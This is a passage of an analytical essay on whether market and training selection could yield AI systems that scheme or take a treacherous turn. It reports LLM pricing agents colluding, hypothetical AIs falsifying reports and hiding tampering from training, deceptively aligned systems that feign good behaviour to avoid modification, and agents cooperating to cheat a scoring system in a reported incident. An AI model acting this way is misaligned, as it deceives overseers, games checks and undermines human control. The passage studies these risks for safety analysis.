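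There is some evidence from real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. One would expect this if the software softened competition rather than just helping each station price better.

### Language models that set prices

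In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into almost the same simulated market. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

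Fish and her co-authors tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. In the first they repeated that profit came first, and in the second they noted that a lower price usually means more sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher with the first, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge. When the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with about 1.47 under competition and about 1.92 under a monopoly.

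The agents often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's price then rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. So these agents acted partly on a written expectation of how a rival would react, a form of foresight that the Q-learning programs didn't have.

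Keppo and his co-authors varied the evaluation window by telling agents based on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1 to maximise profits over longer or shorter periods. They also varied the number of sellers and the data each one could see.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
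| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The first three rows fit the theory well, but a prompt may not be a reliable way to set a window. When Fish's team told their agents that earlier profits were better than later ones, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents even wrote more about price wars than before, and the researchers speculate that mentioning the future made the model pay more attention to it.

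Small differences in how a company sets up its agent can also determine whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market, in which buyers see the products as identical and the cheapest seller gets every sale. Most ordinary learning algorithms ended up near the competitive price. Language models could keep prices high when they were shown their rival's past prices and set one price each round. When they were instead shown a summary of past results and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 rounds, their prices drifted down towards the competitive price.

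When the researchers paired agents with different setups, one sometimes held its price high while the other learned to sell just below it. The first occasionally cut its price to make some sales, then raised it again. Nobody had assigned these roles. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that, legally, collusion requires an agreement, so high prices that arise without communication are generally lawful. A company whose software earns more this way has little reason to replace it.

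### Why this is far from a seizure of power

The pricing experiments show that systems can act together without anybody planning it. They also show that this sort of coordination requires practice. The programs received a profit figure after every round, often for hundreds of thousands of rounds. When an attempt to raise prices failed, they lost a little money and could try again. Systems that attempted to seize power together would get no practice rounds, and if the attempt failed, their overseers would probably switch them off.

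Punishment also works differently. A seller avoids undercutting its rival because the rival can retaliate in the next round. In a seizure of power, a system that moved too early would ruin the attempt by alerting the humans, and the other systems might never have another round in which to punish it.

Competition can work against coordination. When Fish and her co-authors had an agent with the profit-first instructions compete against one whose instructions mentioned lower prices, the second agent priced lower and earned more. Two profit-first agents would have earned more in total than this pair did. But a company that copies whichever agent earned more in one market will copy the one that priced lower. If enough companies did this, high prices could become harder to sustain, even though every seller would have preferred them.

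Talking doesn't necessarily solve the problem, and even a planned agreement between capable models can fail almost at once. In a 2026 simulation by Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, three language models ran competing vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to an account quoted by Reece (2026), the models were paying $1.50 a bottle, the agreed minimum was $2.15, and Sol dropped its price to $2.14 as soon as the others had agreed. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance to take its rivals' customers.

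The number of sellers also matters. Keppo's team found almost no effect on prices with five patient agents, and an economy-wide seizure of power could involve thousands of systems. But those systems might not make decisions independently. Many AI products are built on a few foundation models, and copies of one model will often respond to the same situation in the same way without having to learn to coordinate. Keppo and colleagues found that a larger and a smaller version of the same kind of model kept prices 21% above the competitive level, nearly as high as two identical agents did. A language model paired with a Q-learning program kept prices only 2–8% above that level.

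Acting together may therefore be the easiest part of a treacherous turn for AI systems, since copying can provide much of the coordination. Copies may also fail together because they share a fault, which would not be a treacherous turn. Even identical copies would still need a way to recognize the right moment. Bacteria rely on a threshold that countless earlier infections have tuned. AI systems facing their first chance at a takeover would need either a habit that happened to fit the situation or the ability to work out what would happen if they struck. The pricing agents that wrote notes about avoiding price wars were already reasoning about the consequences of their actions to a small degree.

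## When selection produces systems that plan

Natural selection has no foresight, but it produced humans, who make long-term plans, including plans to seize power. A process without foresight can therefore produce systems that plan. If training or competition selects AI systems that can predict the results of a takeover attempt, those systems can judge when to make one, even if no earlier takeovers have shaped their timing.

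The main reply to the four-step argument is that selection can produce systems that plan. Elster conceded this for biology when he traced human patience back to natural selection. On this view, a payoff in round 100 still adds nothing to success in round 1, but planning spreads because it already helps in round 1, for example by finding a shorter delivery route. A system that can plan can then plan for an event that has never happened, which bacteria can't do with quorum sensing.

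### When planning pays

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) worked out what this could mean for machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Image classifiers generally aren't optimizers either, because training has tuned them to do a job without making them search.

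Training could also find a network that runs its own search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training process that found it the base optimizer. The two can have different objectives. Evolution selected human brains for leaving descendants, yet some people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an existence proof, but warn that the analogy doesn't hold under intense scrutiny.

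Whether planning helps depends on the task. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Chess has far too many positions for that, so the best programs search ahead. Hubinger and colleagues capture the difference in a small model. Training has a fixed amount of effort P to spend, and the environment contains N kinds of situation that each require different behaviour. Giving the system x units of search ability costs f(x), and the rest of the effort goes into ready-made rules, spread evenly over the N situations. The effort that benefits each situation is then

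(P − f(x))/N + x

As N grows, each kind of situation gets a smaller share of the rules, but the search ability works in all of them. Suppose for simplicity that each unit of search takes c units of P, so f(x) = cx. The expression becomes P/N + x(1 − c/N), which rises with x whenever N is greater than c. Let P be 1,000 and c be 50. With ten kinds of situation, putting all of P into rules gives each kind 100 units, while putting it all into search gives each only 20. With a thousand kinds, rules give each 1 unit and search still gives 20.

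So selection for present performance can favour planning if the environment is varied enough, although Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it ignores how training would produce a planner. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and much of a planning algorithm may have to be in place before any of it helps. Elster's protein example has the same problem, because the only route to a better form goes through a worse one. Engineers can avoid this problem by writing the algorithm themselves, as programmers did with the search procedure in chess programs.

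Companies also have a reason to want systems that plan. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems would fake good behaviour to gain power, Carlsmith (2023) expects demand for systems that can follow an instruction like making a lot of money for a company over the next year. A system probably couldn't do that well without planning ahead.

### Where foresight enters Christiano's story

Christiano describes influence-seeking systems in Part II of *What failure looks like*. His story has four steps:

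1. Training tries out huge numbers of policies (ways of choosing what to do) and keeps those that score well. Eventually these include policies that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve specific goals.
2. Some of these policies seek influence. They score well too, because performing well in training is a good way to obtain influence.
3. After release, the influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless. They might sell good services, for instance, or give sensible advice so that people consult them more often.
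4. Society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. The systems now have more to gain from the aftermath of such a failure than from continuing to behave well, so they stop.

Step 1 needs no foresight, but the "because" in step 2 does. A policy that values influence but doesn't connect it with good scores has no reason to do its task well. It might take whatever influence it can get during training, which would usually lower its score. To score well for the sake of influence, it has to represent the influence that a good score will bring.

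This is easy to miss because Christiano introduces influence-seeking with examples as different as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. A corrupt bureaucrat can work diligently for years to win a promotion he intends to abuse. A bramble spreads wherever it can, and limits its growth only if doing so helped its ancestors. Both tend to expand their influence, but only the bureaucrat could carry out step 2.

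Step 4 also depends on foresight. Christiano attributes the change in behaviour to a change in the systems' incentives. But a new incentive changes what a system does only if the system can detect that recovery has become impossible and work out what it could gain. Selection can't have tuned this response, because no system has been in that position before.

Hubinger and colleagues also treat Christiano's influence-seeking systems as mesa-optimizers that pretend to share the objective they are trained on. On that reading, Part II describes many scheming systems that competition spreads through the economy. It differs from Bostrom's story in the number of systems and how they gain power, but both stories require a hidden aim.

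Christiano leaves open how often training would produce such systems. Training gradually modifies policies that already work, so it might settle on roughly the right motives before any policy is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But once policies are that sophisticated, a slight increase in influence-seeking could raise a policy's score as much as a slightly better grasp of the intended goal. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

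In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Christiano described a version that needs less foresight at the start. An AI runs a warehouse, and its developers train its successors on reports of how well deliveries went. Suppose the AI falsifies the reports, and the developers find out and add the episode to the training data as a mistake. The next AI might learn to leave the reports alone, or it might learn to keep any record of its tampering out of the training data, because both lessons are consistent with what happened.

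Selection can easily favour small falsifications that nobody notices, such as the misleading sales pitches in El and Zou's experiment, because they raise the score immediately. But no earlier version has earned a reward by permanently cutting off the developers, so a system that did this would have to generalise far from small cases, or plan. Christiano also described systems with an unrelated long-term aim that perform well only so that developers will make more systems like them. He called that possibility radically more speculative.

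### Why the system has to infer that training will end

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for a system that pursues its training objective only to avoid modification. They illustrate it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. The robot gets five runs, and training can modify it only after each of the first two.

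If the robot goes to B in the first run, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, training doesn't change its objective, and it can go to B in the remaining three runs. A robot that understands this will go to A twice and then to B.

After two runs, a robot that really aims for A has the same record as the deceptive robot, so selection doesn't favour the deceptive one, as the four-step argument predicts. The three later visits to B affect the deceptive robot's behaviour only because the robot itself takes them into account.

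For a real system to behave like this robot, Hubinger and colleagues think it must meet three conditions:

- Its objective extends beyond the next time training modifies it.
- It can model the fact that training is selecting it, and has some idea of what training selects for.
- It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

Training could teach a system to meet the first two conditions. Some tasks require planning from one run to the next, and knowing what earns a good score helps a system earn one. But Hubinger and colleagues think a system could hardly discover by exploration that the threat of modification can disappear. It would have to work this out by abstract reasoning, or start with some expectation that nothing lasts forever.

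The purchasing agent that underpaid small suppliers on their last order could learn that cheating on last orders is safe because it had handled thousands of them. A system still in training has never been through the end of its own training. If it behaves well because it expects that end, it is doing something selection could not have taught it directly.

A system might behave deceptively because it wrongly believes that it has a chance to betray its developers, or that one is coming. Foresight lets systems prepare for unprecedented events, but it doesn't guarantee that they will get the timing right.

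### The case for expecting schemers

If honest and deceptive systems score equally well, we need some other reason to expect the deceptive ones, and Carlsmith looks for one. He defines a schemer as an AI that understands how its training works and aims for high scores to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a system must care about results after the current "episode", his term for the period that training pushes it to optimise over. An episode is close to what we have been calling the evaluation window.

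Carlsmith worries mainly because so many goals could turn a system into a schemer. A system that does its task sincerely needs a fairly specific goal to score well, but a schemer might want to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness. Power would help with any of these goals, so if good scores lead to power, any of them gives the system a reason to score well.

Carlsmith argues that the possibility of training producing a schemer deserves substantial weight, because there are so many ways to end up with one. This is a vaguer version of the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because there are more kinds of schemer. He doesn't rely on the stronger version, which he compares to guessing where Bob had dinner without knowing whether he likes Mexican or Chinese food. Ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one is weak evidence about Bob's choice, because he may just prefer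 Mexican food. Training might likewise favour sincere systems, however many possible schemers there are.

This argument is about the supply of variants. If 90% of the goals that training could find would produce schemers, and all of them scored equally well, selection would leave that share at 90%. But schemers must do extra reasoning, such as checking whether they have a chance to escape, and this may hurt their performance. If it puts them at a 2% disadvantage each round, as in our market for customer-service systems, their share falls from 90% to 54% after 100 rounds and 14% after 200. Training a neural network isn't really a market with rounds, and Carlsmith allows that the disadvantage may be too small to matter. He also suggests that developers could increase it, for example by giving systems less time to think.

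Scheming may not work as a plan, because training may change a system's goals even if it performs well. In the common story, the schemer scores well to prevent this change. Carlsmith asks us to imagine stacking bricks in the desert for a million years to earn a fortune for our favourite charity, while a machine keeps adjusting our brains to make us better at stacking bricks. We might end up caring about a different charity, or mainly about bricks.

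Carlsmith puts the probability that a system will scheme at about 25% if it is goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat better than humans, and if developers trained it by standard methods on long, varied tasks. He calls this a gut estimate. The overall probability that competition produces a schemer also depends on how likely developers are to build such a system.

### One behaviour, several motives

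Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the "behavioral selection model" in 2025 to predict the motives of AI systems. It starts from the behaviour that training rewards and asks which motives would lead a system to behave that way. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, discusses three kinds of system that would do well:

| Kind of system | What it aims for | What to expect after release |
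|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Selection itself, or something close to it, such as reward | Inventive ways to get rewarded, possibly including manipulation |
| Schemer | A long-term goal that power would serve | Attempts to weaken oversight and eventually take control |
| Kludge | A mixture of things that went with high scores in training, such as flattering users | Probably no competent pursuit of unprecedented strategies |

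When each performs as well as it can, all three behave identically in training. All of them will exploit a flaw in a test if doing so raises the score, so a developer who catches a system cheating can't tell from that which kind it is. Only the schemer could take a treacherous turn in the strict sense. As with the two customer-service systems at the start, selection can neither favour the schemer over the kludge nor remove the schemer.

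The follow-up post also warns that the model leaves out how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them, and that this reflection might be the main influence on its motives. Evolution explains some human motives, but many come from culture, and AI systems that share memories and communicate with each other after release might develop something similar.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) instead traces the motives to characters in the training text. It proposes that a language model first learns to simulate many of these characters, and that later training brings out one of them, the helpful assistant, and refines it. If so, Carlsmith may be wrong to count possible goals, because what matters is how common each kind of character is. A maximiser could pursue nearly any object, but few characters in books or on the internet care only about staples. Traitors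 who pretend to be loyal are much more common, so this account doesn't rule out schemers. It does suggest that developers can influence which motives a model acquires, and the paper recommends adding good AI role models to the training data.

### The charge of circularity

Boudry and Friederich object that an AI that hides its selfish aims must already have them, so selection for hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to anyone who, like Hendrycks, tries to explain selfishness by selection.

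It works less well against Hubinger's robot, which has no selfish aim. The robot avoids modification only because a modified robot would stop going to corner B. Similarly, a system whose goal is to get staples has a reason to stay in operation and acquire resources, whether or not it cares about itself. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence: many of the same means are useful for very different goals. Boudry and Friederich mention the idea but leave it outside the scope of their paper.

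An account of AI deception can therefore avoid the circularity, but only by changing its explanation. The system gets its goal from some accident of training, and it turns to concealment because it reasons about how to achieve that goal. Neither step involves selection for selfishness, so Boudry and Friederich can fairly say that the account is no longer Darwinian. Someone who fears deception could fairly reply that this doesn't make it less likely.

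### Can a single training run do it?

Boudry and Friederich also require a gradual build-up over many generations that designers fail to correct. A single training run might seem to get around this requirement, because it modifies one system in a very large number of small steps, and no human examines the system after each step. A dangerous disposition could develop between inspections, before any customer has used the product.

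This weakens the part of the demand that concerns correction, but the change still has to be gradual. A system halfway to becoming a schemer might spend effort on plotting without yet being any good at it, and so score worse than a system that just did its job. Carlsmith considers this a serious objection to the claim that training could turn an ordinary system into a schemer, but not a decisive one, because similar arguments about evolution have turned out to be wrong, such as the argument that it couldn't produce eyes.

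The goal can also come first. Suppose developers train a system to increase a company's profits over a year, and it ends up with the goal of increasing them indefinitely. Carlsmith points out that goals may not come with time limits by default. While the system knows nothing about its training, this goal makes it behave almost exactly as its developers intended, and training penalizes the goal only when the system gives up some of this year's profit for later gains. Then the system learns that its developers will modify it if it scores badly. It now has a reason to hide any plans they would dislike, even though its goal hasn't changed and no earlier version had to be slightly deceptive.

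This removes the need for deception to build up over generations, but the system still needs power. If it is capable enough to take control by itself, one training run may be enough. If not, its goal has to survive in later systems. Carlsmith gives the example of a GPT-6 that is too weak to take over and a GPT-8 that would be strong enough. GPT-6 would have to influence the goals of GPT-7, which would have to influence those of GPT-8, while humans monitored all of them. The process would then again take several generations, giving the designers chances to intervene.

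Carlsmith considers two ways around this. The later systems might have similar goals anyway, because developers train them in similar ways. Or GPT-8 might take over and then reward GPT-6 for its help, which would require GPT-6 to trust a system that doesn't exist yet. The first seems less far-fetched, given how many AI products share a foundation model, though products built on the same model won't necessarily have the same long-term goal.

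Christiano also doubts that every badly motivated system would be patient. He told Filan that some might just want a good performance review, or might take an island in the Caribbean instead of waiting to seize everything. Developers could learn from such failures, but they would have to recognise that a small, silly failure can have the same cause as a catastrophic one.

### The dilemma

The competition story can explain a treacherous turn if it includes planning agents with hidden long-term aims, but it then depends on the usual case for expecting AI systems of that kind. Much of the story's appeal was that it avoided that case. Without such agents, the only treacherous turns it can explain are those that come from the lucky variants and overextended habits discussed in the previous section.

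The usual argument depends on assumptions that need defending. Carlsmith assumes that the systems he discusses make and carry out plans based on models of the world, and he acknowledges that this assumption isn't innocuous. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches through options will have a coherent objective, and they acknowledge that this needs more study. Pointing out that companies compete won't persuade someone who rejects these assumptions.

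Competition still matters when systems can plan, because it gives companies a reason to build systems that plan over long periods and to trust them with money and infrastructure before anybody understands their motives. Carlsmith thinks that a lot of useful work, including AI safety research, may not need systems with long-term goals. But a company whose customers want more profit by next year may train them anyway. Competition then explains why there are so many planners with so much power, but it doesn't explain their hidden aims.

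The choice is also less sharp than it sounds, because foresight comes in degrees. Carlsmith notes that a system that cares only about its score in the current episode can still fake good behaviour, or even try to escape, if that would raise the score and the episode is long enough. A system that looks a week ahead might conceal a theft until Friday, but it has no reason to pass up a theft this week for the sake of a takeover in ten years. So anyone who tells a competition story about systems that plan has to explain how far ahead those systems look, and why they would look far enough to wait for a decisive moment.

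We have evidence that AI agents can act together against the rules. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation with Redwood Research into a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the incident involved about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, and that agents coordinated without permission for days to make a scoring system accept results they had cheated to get.

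Unlike the pricing programs in Calvano's experiments, these agents cooperated without hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. This makes coordination look easier for systems that can communicate and reason about what others will do. The reported goal of cheating a test sounds more like fitness-seeking than a long-term plan for power, although the cheating alone isn't enough to establish the motive. This is evidence about agents rather than about what markets select, since no customers had chosen these agents over their rivals for being good at conspiring.

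### The planners who are already here

Someone could answer that the dilemma is unreal, because a competitive economy would contain plenty of foresight even if no AI system ever planned anything. Firms make ten-year plans, governments prepare for wars, and people often hide their intentions from each other.

A real economy can produce every part of a treacherous turn on a small scale. Suppose a company sells software to hospitals, and its managers know the software has a serious flaw. They hide the flaw, keep prices low and wait until the hospitals can't operate without the product. Then they raise the price and refuse to let anyone inspect the code. The managers have concealed an aim, waited, coordinated with each other and recognised the right moment.

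But their aim was to make money from hospitals. Elster would ask anyone who sees a long-term plot in this market to name the plotters. We could name the managers, but they plotted only against their customers. A plan to take control away from humans in general would need a planner who wanted that, and few people would. A dictator might well want to seize power with an army of obedient machines, but that would be a coup planned by humans that left at least one human in control, so it isn't a catastrophe driven by selection.

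Human planning matters more when separate plans add up to a result that nobody planned. If companies in several industries hid flaws in their systems, as the hospital supplier did, a country could become as dependent on flawed systems as the grid operators who relied on reassuring summaries. In this case the companies would be hiding the flaws deliberately, even though nobody had decided to make the country dependent on flawed systems. If several of the flaws came to light in the same week, the people in charge would be as surprised as if someone had planned it.

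## Whether gradual selection can end in sudden collapse

A danger such as a hidden flaw can build up over years and do its damage in a single week, so selection that moves in small steps can still do sudden harm. Some things do decline steadily, as a candle burns down, but things that repair themselves often fail suddenly because they can repair only so much damage at a time.

### A fishery with a threshold

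Let x be the stock of fish in a bay, as a share of the most the bay can support. Without fishing, the stock grows at the rate x(1 − x). Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed, and slow again when the bay is nearly full. It is fastest at x = 0.5, where it reaches 0.25. If boats catch fish at a constant rate h, the stock changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x) − h

Competition pushes h up. A crew with a slightly better net earns more than its rivals, who copy the net or go out of business, and nobody has to look beyond the current season. The stock stops changing when growth equals the catch, which happens at

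x = (1 ± √(1 − 4h))/2

The stock settles at the larger of these two values. If it ever drops below the smaller one, the fish can't replace what the boats take, and the stock falls to zero.

| Catch rate h | Stock settles at | Stock collapses if it drops below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.26 | No resting level | Collapses from any level |

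Each increase up to 0.25 lowers the stock by a tenth of the bay's capacity. The increase from 0.25 to 0.26 is no bigger than the one before it, but it wipes out the whole stock, because the fish can never grow back faster than 0.25. The crews can't see this in their catches, which go up at every step and stay at a record high at 0.26 until the fish run out.

A "sudden" collapse here is one that is out of proportion to the last step, and it can be slow. A stock that starts at 0.5 takes about 14 units of time to disappear at a catch rate of 0.26, and about three at 0.35. One unit is roughly the time a very small unfished stock takes to nearly triple.

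The collapse also depends on the boats catching the same amount however few fish remain. If they instead caught a fixed fraction e of the stock, the stock would settle at 1 − e and shrink smoothly as e increased, with no sudden collapse. Competition can push up e just as it pushed up h. Whether the harm is gradual therefore depends more on whether the pressure eases as the damage grows than on the size of the steps. A crew with a loan to repay, for example, may well fish harder when fish get scarce.

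### Evolutionary suicide

In the fishery, the pressure comes from outside the stock, but a population can also collapse because of its own evolution. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide* (Gyllenberg and Parvinen, 2001) defines evolutionary suicide as a process in which a viable population adapts in such a way that it can no longer persist. Vitale and Kisdi (2018) explain that a population's size depends on its traits, such as how much food its members collect and how much they expose themselves to predators. An evolving trait can therefore act as h does and carry the population past the point where its resting level disappears.

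Selection doesn't stop a group from gradually weakening, because it compares individuals with each other. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light, even though a forest of tall trees gets no more light than a forest of short ones. Each increase in height can benefit that tree while leaving the forest a little weaker.

In these models, adaptation can drive a population extinct (evolutionary suicide) only if the transition to extinction is discontinuous. If the population instead shrank smoothly towards zero as the trait approached the value at which it could no longer survive, the last few survivors would have almost no competition. Variants further from that value would then outgrow those closer to it, and selection would reverse before the population died out.

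Gyllenberg and Parvinen also show that evolutionary suicide can't happen in one standard family of models with age structure. It requires a newcomer's success to depend directly on the traits of the individuals already there, as well as on the state of the shared environment.

*Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* mentions unpublished results in which evolution gradually makes a population more viable and then leads to its sudden collapse. If that can happen, an improving record like the one in Bostrom's story could mislead people even without a schemer. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* describes a predator whose diet broadens through selection until it is no longer protected against invasion by a second species. The predator persists until that species arrives, and then it dies out abruptly.

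All of this comes from mathematics, and there is less evidence from living things. In *Can adaptation lead to extinction?* (2005), López-Sepulcre and Rankin trace the idea to the biologist J.B.S. Haldane, who pointed out that what is good for individuals need not be good for their population. They attribute the prediction of extinction itself to a few highly mathematical models.

The clearest experimental cases involve *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When these bacteria starve, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, where a small minority turn into hardy spores and many of the others die. Some strains, called cheaters, produce few spores on their own but more than their share in a mixed group. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that in repeated laboratory experiments cheaters spread rapidly, and that in some cases the population then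 crashed or went extinct. Selection favored cheating at every stage until too few cooperators remained to exploit.

In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) paired nine natural strains of the same species in every combination. In most mixes the strains harmed each other, and some whole populations died out. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers brought together strains from distant places instead of watching one population evolve towards collapse.

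*Approaches to Macroevolution* lists candidates from nature, such as large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals, all of which may help individuals while making their species more likely to go extinct. Any added risk is spread over very long periods, and nobody has watched one of these traits lead to a sudden collapse. Extinct populations are hard to study, so we should expect few examples even if evolutionary suicide is fairly common, but the lack of examples isn't evidence that it is common. The bacteria show that selection can destroy a population in a flask, but we don't know how often it does so elsewhere.

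### Hidden risk in finance

Companies are not bacteria, and their managers can look ahead. Finance is therefore a better test for our purposes.

Suppose a fund earns 4% a year more than its rivals by taking a risk that investors can't see. Each year there is a 5% chance of a shock that wipes the fund out. It has a 60% chance of surviving ten years (0.95¹⁰), and if it does, it will be 48% ahead (1.04¹⁰). On average, the strategy loses 1.2% a year compared with the rivals (0.95 × 1.04 = 0.988). But an investor who compares the records of surviving funds sees only the 48% lead.

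The second premise of the four-step argument is that selection can't favour a trait because of a payoff that hasn't arrived. For the same reason, it can't weed out a trait because of a loss that hasn't arrived. This lack of foresight keeps competition from preparing a betrayal, but also from avoiding a crash.

Whether the crash is sudden for the whole market depends on whether the funds face the same shock. Take 100 funds that all use this strategy:

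| | Separate shocks | One shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures in the first year | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of no failures in the first year | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance of no failures in ten years | Practically zero | 60% |
| Chance that all fail in the first year | Practically zero | 5% |

When shocks hit funds separately, a few funds fail early and investors learn the strategy's risks. But if one shock hits all the funds, investors will probably see ten years of excellent results and no failures before it comes. They will move money into the strategy during those years, so they will have more to lose when the shock hits.

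Two years before the financial crisis, Raghuram Rajan, then director of research at the International Monetary Fund, warned of something very close to this in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005). He contrasts the bank managers of the 1950s, who drew a largely fixed salary, with modern investment managers, whose pay depends on beating their competitors. He thinks this gives modern managers a reason to take "tail risks", which bring good returns nearly all the time and a severe loss very occasionally. Such risks are the easiest to hide from investors who receive periodic reports. The evaluation window, here the period over which a manager earns a bonus, is far too short to give a true picture of the manager's performance.

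Rajan also expects managers to herd. A manager who loses money on the same investments as everyone else has an excuse, but one who avoids a popular investment may lose clients long before he turns out to be right. Herding turns many separate risks into a shared one. Even apparently unrelated investments can fail together. Rajan cites research on the summer of 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and correlations that had been zero or negative jumped to one almost overnight.

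He thought financial development had made the world much better off but might also have created a greater, though still small, chance of a catastrophic meltdown. He didn't predict a crash. In the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2005) of his paper, one speaker compared finance to transport. People who once walked came to depend on planes, trains and hubs such as O'Hare Airport. They grew complacent about safety, and the worst accidents became much bigger.

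We might hope that investors could spot the dangerous funds by studying their records more carefully. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, prove that records alone aren't enough. A manager with no skill can sell a kind of insurance against some market event and add the premiums to the fund. If the event doesn't happen, the fund looks brilliant. If it does, the payout takes everything. To multiply a fund's returns by factors x₁, x₂, …, x_T over T years, such a manager needs luck, but the chance of success is at least

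1/(x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

For an extra 10% a year over ten years, that comes to 39%. On a $100 million fund with typical fees, the unskilled manager can expect to earn more than $40 million, compared with over $80 million for a manager who really can beat the market by that much. For an extra 4% a year, the chance of surviving ten years is at least 68%, so the fund in our example, at 60%, is not the best imitation possible.

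Lengthening the evaluation window helps little. If investors hold back the performance bonus until the end of the ten years, the 39% of unskilled managers who get that far will each have a fund worth about $352 million. The expected bonus is still about $43 million, because the survivors' apparent gains exactly offset their smaller number. The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone, which means investors have to see what the managers are doing.

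Foster and Young add that it hardly matters to investors whether the manager is a con artist or sincerely believes he can outsmart the market. Both produce the same record and the same crash. Both are functionally deceptive, and the sincere manager may deceive investors more effectively.

Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks bundled mortgages into securities, supposedly to pass the risk on to investors around the world. But many of the largest banks kept the risk of rare, severe losses on their own books, with too little capital to cover it. This was profitable for years. When American house prices fell, these banks suffered heavy losses at the same time and cut back their lending, and world trade and production dropped sharply. Many of the people involved were planning for profits and bonuses, and some were dishonest, but the crash could be sudden without anyone intending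 it.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI could create a similar exposure if many organisations came to rely on a few models that fail in the same circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a few models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a single fault could cause harm in several sectors at once.

Competition can produce sudden collapse even when every buyer chooses sensibly. Suppose 100 hospitals each run their own scheduling system, and each system has a 5% chance of a serious failure in any year. If they all switched to the same AI model, with a 1% chance of failure, each hospital would be safer, and the average number of failures would fall from five a year to one. But all 100 hospitals would now fail together, on average in one year out of 100, and there would be an 18% chance of this happening within twenty years.

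Buying from different developers may not solve the problem, because their models' mistakes don't seem to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies.

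Comparing models' shared errors with random guessing can overstate how correlated they are, because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others and two models could independently choose the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by checking how often other models chose each wrong answer. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, using a score that is 0 when a pair agrees on errors only as often as expected by chance and 1 when agreement is as high as possible. They also estimated how differently two models work by testing how well a compression program could shrink their writing together. The most similar pairs had an average score of 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. The correlation therefore remains after the correction, though it is smaller than the raw figures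 suggest, and buyers might halve it by choosing models that differ by the compression measure. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning had almost no effect.

There is similar evidence from other tasks, of uneven quality:

- *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of code written by twelve models for 224 problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than independent programs would have. Taking a majority vote among five of them gave less than half the gain in reliability that independence would have allowed.
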